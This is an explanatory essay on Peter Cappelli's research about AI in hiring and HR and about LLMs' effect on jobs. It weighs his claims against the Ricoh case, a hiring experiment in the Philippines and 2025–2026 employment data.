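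Cappelli set out the problem with Prasanna Tambe, a Wharton colleague who studies technology and labor, and Valery Yakubovich of ESSEC Business School in France. In *Artificial intelligence in human resources management*, Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich (2019) asked why HR departments found it so hard to use methods that worked well in marketing and finance. They drew partly on workshops that brought together academic data scientists and people who did this work inside companies.

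To train a program, someone has to define a good employee, which is difficult when so much work is done in teams. The records are also scattered. Cappelli told Knowledge at Wharton that companies often kept applicants' details and performance ratings in separate databases, and tended to throw out the applicants' details once they had hired someone. Sometimes the manager in charge of one database refused to share it.

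Employers also have little data on their workers. An online advertiser can record millions of clicks, but a firm that wants to know why people quit has perhaps one observation per employee. The events that matter most, such as dismissals for poor performance, are rare.

Suppose a firm has hired 200 people over five years and dismissed four of them for poor performance. A program that predicts no dismissals would be right 98 percent of the time but useless. The firm then looks for warning signs in the old applications and finds that half of the 200 had recently changed jobs, including all four who were dismissed. The pattern may be chance, because four dismissals scattered at random would all land in the same half about 12 percent of the time. If the firm checks 20 traits that are unrelated to each other, each of which divides its hires in half, it has about a 92 percent chance of finding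 at least one that puts all four in the same half, even if none of the traits has anything to do with performance. More computing power would not help, because it would only let the firm check more traits.

Using machine learning to hire also raises fairness and legal problems. A program trained on past employees favors applicants who resemble those who did well before, and in many firms those were white men. Removing sex from the data may not help much, because other details, such as the courses someone took in college, can correlate with it. Cappelli compared this with older hiring methods, in which a manager might see five scores from tests and interviews and could say which ones had determined the decision. A machine-learning program may combine those five with everything else in the file, even commuting distance, into a single number. He granted that this number might well predict performance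 better, but an employer who has to defend a decision needs to know what produced it.

The last obstacle is how employees react. Cappelli's example was a program that decides who works on Saturdays and gives the same person two in a row. Complaining to the supervisor doesn't help, because the supervisor didn't make the schedule and can't promise to make up for it next week. Cappelli thought that employees' feelings about a company depend heavily on their supervisor, and that firms had not considered what would happen when they took such decisions away from supervisors.

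Tambe and colleagues based their remedies on three principles: causal reasoning, randomization and experiments, and contributions from employees. Causal reasoning means asking why a trait predicts performance before acting on it. If people with long commutes quit because they are tired, the firm could change their hours instead of rejecting such applicants. Experiments let a firm compare a new method with the old one on similar groups of people. Choosing at random can also be fair when the program scores candidates almost equally. Employees are more likely to accept a system if they helped decide which factors it uses.

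In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, Cappelli and Tambe also advised firms to get their data together before hiring expensive data scientists, and to start with small decisions, such as suggesting a training course, where a mistake does little harm. At a couple of companies, managers chose software together, and the people who ran performance reviews could not buy a system unless it could share data with the hiring staff. Cappelli was not hopeful about great discoveries, because researchers had studied these questions for a long time, but he thought current practice was "so lousy" that improving on it might not be hard.

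He was especially wary of vendors. Their programs are usually built from other firms' data, so he told employers to test them on their own data before buying. He added that if a hiring method screens out a protected group at a higher rate, which is called adverse impact, the employer's only legal defense is to show that the method predicts performance in its own workplace. That is somewhat too strict, because federal guidelines from 1978 let an employer rely on another firm's study if the jobs are similar enough. Small employers also have too little data to follow his advice. The invented firm with four dismissals, for example, could not tell a good program from a bad one by testing it on its own records. Such employers have to trust someone else's evidence or do without.

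Cappelli's CV lists, without dates, advisory board roles at three hiring-technology firms: Taleo, which made applicant screening software; SkillSurvey, which collects references online; and HireIQ, which sold automated interviews. These roles gave him a closer view of the products than most academics have. They are also a possible conflict of interest, although his published comments on such products have been mostly critical.

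### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best test so far of AI in hiring is an experiment by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). A recruitment firm that hires customer service workers in the Philippines randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, based on the interview and a standardized test. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to still be there after 30 days, although professional recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

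These percentages are based on all applicants, including those never hired. Since starts and 30-day retention rose by nearly the same proportion, people who started after an AI interview stayed at about the same rate as other new hires. The firm benefited by filling more jobs from the same pool without losing people faster, but the figures do not show that it picked better workers. Thirty days is also a short time to judge an employee.

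Small data was not an obstacle in this experiment, because the firm had a huge number of applicants for similar jobs and a voice agent built on an LLM can hold an interview without first being trained on the employer's own records. The 2019 paper was mainly about programs trained on those records, and Cappelli wrote about LLMs separately in a 2024 article. The experiment is more encouraging than the paper about applicants' reactions, since 78 percent of those given a choice picked the AI. But they were choosing an interviewer for about half an hour, which is a much smaller matter than letting a program set their schedules. The AI also drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision, which fits Cappelli's advice to ask every candidate consistent questions. The firm left the decision to people, so it avoided much of the problem of explaining a score.

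In his 2026 column on AI and cheating in hiring, Cappelli returns to a worry he discussed in 2012, when applicants were learning which keywords would get them past screening software. He said then that firms would see only the people who knew how to game the system. Applicants can now do this much more easily, because an LLM can rewrite a résumé to match any job advertisement in seconds. The Philippine experiment, which used short interviews for entry-level jobs, provides little evidence about how well AI interviews work when candidates have AI help with their answers.

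Most companies are using AI for more ordinary purposes than choosing employees. Kalff and Simbeck (2026), in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?*, studied German firms through interviews, group discussions and a survey with 410 responses. AI had improved what HR departments could do with their data, but firms adopted it mainly to save time and money, and used it mostly for repetitive tasks. How they introduced it was influenced by their digital systems, ethical concerns and co-determination, which in Germany gives employees' representatives a say in some company decisions. These findings agree with the 2019 paper on the importance of organized data and employees' consent. They also suggest that many firms have avoided the hardest of the four obstacles by using AI for paperwork and leaving people to evaluate candidates and employees.

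## What has he found where companies use AI, and does it hold up?

In *Will Large Language Models Really Change How Work Is Done?*, Cappelli, Tambe and Yakubovich (2024) forecast that companies would use LLMs widely but that relatively few jobs would be lost to them. When the article appeared in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, most organizations were still trying out LLMs in small ways. Cappelli later spent a year looking for workplaces where he could compare the work before and after AI arrived.

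### Five problems with using LLMs

Cappelli and his co-authors thought firms would first have trouble capturing their own knowledge. A manager may ask how to adapt the company's products for China, for example, and a good answer depends on the company's own records. Someone has to collect these, discard the junk and keep them current, and employees never write down much of what they know. In one study, only about 11 percent of data scientists had managed to fine-tune an LLM, or train it further, on the data it needed to answer questions about their organization. Audi avoided retraining by having a chatbot look up documents when employees asked questions, but that still requires good documents.

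Checking the output is also hard. Programmers can test code before using it, but nobody can test a marketing strategy that way. In one experiment, most white-collar workers who used an LLM for a writing task handed in its text unedited. Cappelli and colleagues concluded that firms would still need people who know the subject well enough to spot a bad answer.

An LLM can also give different answers to the same question, so two departments with rival plans can each produce a convincing report supporting its own. The reports take almost no work to write, but a senior manager still has to decide between them. Cappelli and his co-authors suggested that one central office produce all the important reports, at least at first.

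Cappelli and his colleagues doubted that the benefits would always justify the cost. Companies already have form letters about late payments and simple chatbots, and many have shown little interest in better customer service. In a study of customer service staff, an AI assistant improved problem resolution by 14 percent. In an experiment with 758 consultants, GPT-4 greatly raised productivity on some tasks and significantly lowered it on others. They called such effects "real but well short of impressive." That seems harsh for the 14 percent gain, which equals six or seven years of productivity growth at 2 percent a year.

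The last problem was how to turn time saved into fewer jobs.

### Why saving 10 percent of the time need not cut 10 percent of the jobs

Most employees do several different tasks, and an LLM may take over only some of them. If typists in a pool all do the same work and each becomes 10 percent more productive, the company can share out the work and employ about 10 percent fewer of them. But if an executive's only personal assistant becomes 10 percent more productive, the executive still needs an assistant, so the company cannot cut the job. In slides for a 2024 talk, *How will ChatGpt/LLM Change the Workplace?*, Cappelli asked whether a tool that did a third of a school principal's work would let anyone cut the principals from a third of the schools.

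Suppose a team of $n$ people saves a share $s$ of its time and the amount of work stays the same. Without moving work between teams, the company can cut at most $sn$ jobs from that team, rounded down to a whole number. For an invented company with 100 employees, the possible cuts are:

| Time saved | One pool of 100 | Twenty teams of five | 100 separate jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
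| 30% | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 | 0 |

If AI saves 10 percent of workers' time, Cappelli's argument that their jobs are safe holds for everyone outside the pool. If it saves 60 percent, the argument holds only for people whose jobs are unlike anyone else's, and only until the company combines jobs. When two assistants each have 60 percent less to do, the company could keep one of them to work for two executives. Cappelli is right that redesigning jobs this way is slow and expensive, but the more time AI saves, the more a company gains by doing it.

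He also expected LLMs to create work, because someone has to load the company's data, set limits on what the program may do and check its answers. He and his co-authors considered contractors and the staff of large outsourcing companies most at risk, because they often do standardized work and a client can buy less of it without dismissing anyone. The client's headcount would not show those losses.

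### Ricoh's insurance claims

Cappelli's most detailed case is Ricoh, a digital services company that used AI to process insurance claims. The *Harvard Business Review* published the case study, and he discussed its figures in a January 2026 interview with Fortune. He describes what appears to be the same project in a column for HRO Today, without naming the company. About 44 employees opened envelopes, identified and sorted the documents, and copied the information into the company's system. Their work was often poor, many of them quit, and the number of claims was rising sharply.

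An LLM could do the task fairly well, but at three times the cost of the employees. A team of six, including three outside consultants, then spent most of a year on a cheaper method that used the cheapest AI tools for part of the work and more expensive ones for the harder documents. Ricoh paid about $500,000 in consultants' fees and then about $200,000 a month for AI, which Cappelli said was more than its entire previous payroll for the task. Output tripled, and headcount fell from 44 to 39. The remaining employees dealt with problems such as missing data and handwriting the AI could not read.

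Ricoh gave Fortune a more favorable account. Ashok Shenoy, a vice president, said the project broke even in less than a year and cut total costs by an estimated 15 percent. He also said the $200,000 a month was less than the old way of working had cost.

Shenoy's 15 percent is hard to square with an AI bill larger than the old payroll, unless he meant the cost of handling a given number of claims. Let $W$ be the old monthly payroll. Counting only wages and AI fees, a 15 percent fall in the cost per claim means

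$$\frac{200{,}000 + \tfrac{39}{44}W}{3W} = 0.85,$$

which gives a payroll of about $120,000 a month, or $33,000 a year for each employee. That is a believable wage for this work. Tripling the old workforce would have cost about $361,000 a month, while the new system costs about $307,000. The difference would repay the consultants' fees in a little over nine months. This is only a reconstruction, and it leaves out the pay of Ricoh's own staff on the project, but it shows that both accounts could be true. It also suggests that the project paid off because Ricoh had many more claims to process.

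Cappelli has described the effect on jobs inconsistently. In the HRO Today column he wrote that headcount "remained the same." In a November 2025 column for HR Executive, *4 surprising finds about how AI is—and isn't—actually working*, he wrote that the project "barely cut headcount" and, a few lines later, that headcount "did not fall." A drop from 44 to 39 is 11 percent. The people who built the system might make up the difference, but Cappelli does not say he counted them.

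The tripled output matters more than those five jobs, because at the old rate Ricoh would have needed 132 people to process that many claims. If the additional claims were new, nobody had to lose a job. But if clerks at other companies used to process them, jobs may have disappeared at those companies, and a study of one unit at Ricoh would not detect that loss.

### The companies Accenture found

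Cappelli found more cases through Accenture, a consulting firm that helps companies introduce AI. He interviewed executives for the Wharton School's *Where AI Works*, a podcast series that Accenture sponsored. The four organizations in his 2025 season were Accenture itself, the manufacturer Jabil, Mastercard and RBC Borealis, the AI unit of the Royal Bank of Canada. (Fortune named the bank as the Royal Bank of Scotland, apparently by mistake.)

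Jabil started with computer vision, which replaced tedious and error-prone visual inspections. It then used machine learning to calibrate colors, which had depended on workers' experience, and later generative AI to help comply with trade rules. The Royal Bank of Canada uses generative AI to help thousands of call-center advisers find information and shorten calls, and machine learning to keep mortgage customers. Mastercard uses AI to detect fraud and is building a system that lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) make purchases for customers.

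Cappelli drew four conclusions from these interviews and a meeting with 30 companies in October 2025. Off-the-shelf AI had not been enough anywhere. Most of the successful projects used machine learning, not LLMs. Headcount had not fallen. The hardest problems were in management, because someone had to work out what each employee did, decide which tasks an AI agent could take over, and get employees to correct its mistakes.

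Accenture chose the companies, and the cases were a few successes with no comparison group. Accenture also sells help with the kind of reorganization that Cappelli found necessary, so his first and third conclusions, which may well be right, are good for its business. The interviewees were mostly executives in charge of AI at their own companies, who had little reason to volunteer in public that people had lost their jobs because of it. In Cappelli's favor, if AI had not reduced headcount where it worked well, it is unlikely to have done so through automation where it failed. The second conclusion may partly reflect timing, since companies had been using machine learning for years before LLMs became common.

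In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) drew on a wider group of more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. About half of American workers reported using AI by January 2026, but Armstrong and Shah thought its effect on job quality was still largely unclear.

A later case of Cappelli's does not fit his fourth conclusion. CHRO Today's *C-TEN Executive Summary* (2026) covers a February talk about a physician-owned health care group in Texas that used chatbots to schedule patients. The group first mapped every type of appointment and made its doctors' offices follow common practices. Completed appointments then rose by 24 percent with no added doctors. The group laid nobody off, but it let its call-center staff shrink as people quit. Some of that increase in appointments may have come from tidying up the schedules, which the group could have done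 without a chatbot.

An employer can therefore avoid layoffs and still end up with fewer jobs. This is especially easy in call centers and claims processing, where turnover is high and many people do the same work. These workplaces are also the closest modern equivalent of the typing pool, so by Cappelli's own reasoning, cuts should come there first.

### Investors and "AI layoffs"

Cappelli thinks many layoffs that companies attribute to AI are meant to please investors, who like job cuts, and that AI gives executives a modern-sounding reason for them. This extends his older argument that accounting rules make cuts look better than they are. In the Fortune interview he cited research on "phantom layoffs," which companies announce but never carry out because the announcement alone can raise the share price. He also pointed to a Harris Poll from early 2025 in which 74 percent of chief executives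 felt they would lose their jobs within two years if they could not show success with AI. They estimated that 35 percent of their AI projects were mostly for show.

The poll is good evidence of pressure to appear successful with AI, but it does not show why any particular company cut jobs. Cappelli presents his explanation for the cuts as a strong belief. Researchers could test it by following companies for a few years after they announce AI layoffs. AI was probably an excuse if the companies refill the jobs or send the work to contractors, but probably not if they produce as much as before with fewer people.

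In February 2026, during a new wave of alarm about AI, Cappelli (2026) argued in *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction* that the costs of introducing AI come early and the savings late. A chief financial officer will hesitate to approve such a project, especially if it replaces low-paid workers and saves little. He thought AI could not do enough of the work in more complicated jobs. Programmers, for example, spend as much as 70 percent of their time on things other than programming. He expected the main benefit to come from new kinds of work, such as analyzing data that companies already have but have never been able to organize. He noted that search engines made research much faster without causing massive job losses.

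He also listed earlier predictions that had failed, including the household robots at the 1964 World's Fair and the claim that half of all jobs were at risk. These failures are a reason to distrust confident forecasts, but the next one could still be right.

### Trucks, radiologists and prices

Cappelli's favorite example of a failed forecast is the prediction that driverless trucks would make truck drivers obsolete by about 2019. He says the forecasters considered what the technology could do but forgot about fuel stops, deliveries, insurance and government rules. If an employee has to ride along to handle these, the company saves nothing on drivers. He adds that the country had a shortage of drivers instead, although in his work on the skills gap he was suspicious of employers who complained of shortages.

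The forecast was badly wrong about timing and had failed by 2019, but it later came partly true. Aurora, an American company, began commercial driverless truck runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Within weeks it put an observer in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request, which lends some support to Cappelli's point about practical obstacles. Forecasts about LLMs may also come partly true later than predicted.

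Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) has a better example for his side. Ten years earlier, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, but radiologists are in greater demand than before. Besides reading scans, they compare them with patients' histories, judge how urgent a case is and sign the reports. An aging population also needs more scans, so growing demand helped protect the jobs, as it did at Ricoh.

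Cappelli's doubt that AI will become cheaper looks weaker. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. A company's total bill can still rise if it moves to better models or uses them more. But the Ricoh team had already found that cheap models could do part of the job, and falling prices let a company use them for more of it. The cost of reorganizing the work, which Cappelli considers the largest, won't necessarily fall in the same way.

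### Evidence on jobs at the end of 2026

AI can also do much more of a job now than when Cappelli made his forecast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. A freelance project is not a whole job, and the model still failed on most of the projects. But freelancers are among the people Cappelli and his co-authors thought most exposed, and a client has much less to reorganize when an agent completes a whole project.

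Employment has changed less than the technology. In a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement," Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not visibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

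These results support Cappelli's prediction that overall job losses would be small. They are less reassuring about young people, although the Canadian figures suggest that something besides AI may be holding back youth hiring. His case studies could easily miss an effect of AI on youth hiring, because a company can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off. He has kept to his general view, as the title of his September 2026 podcast indicates.

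A lasting fall in junior hiring would also worsen one of his five problems. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) point out that people in many skilled occupations start in junior jobs doing mundane tasks. If companies give those tasks to AI and hire fewer beginners, fewer people will gain the experience needed to check its work.
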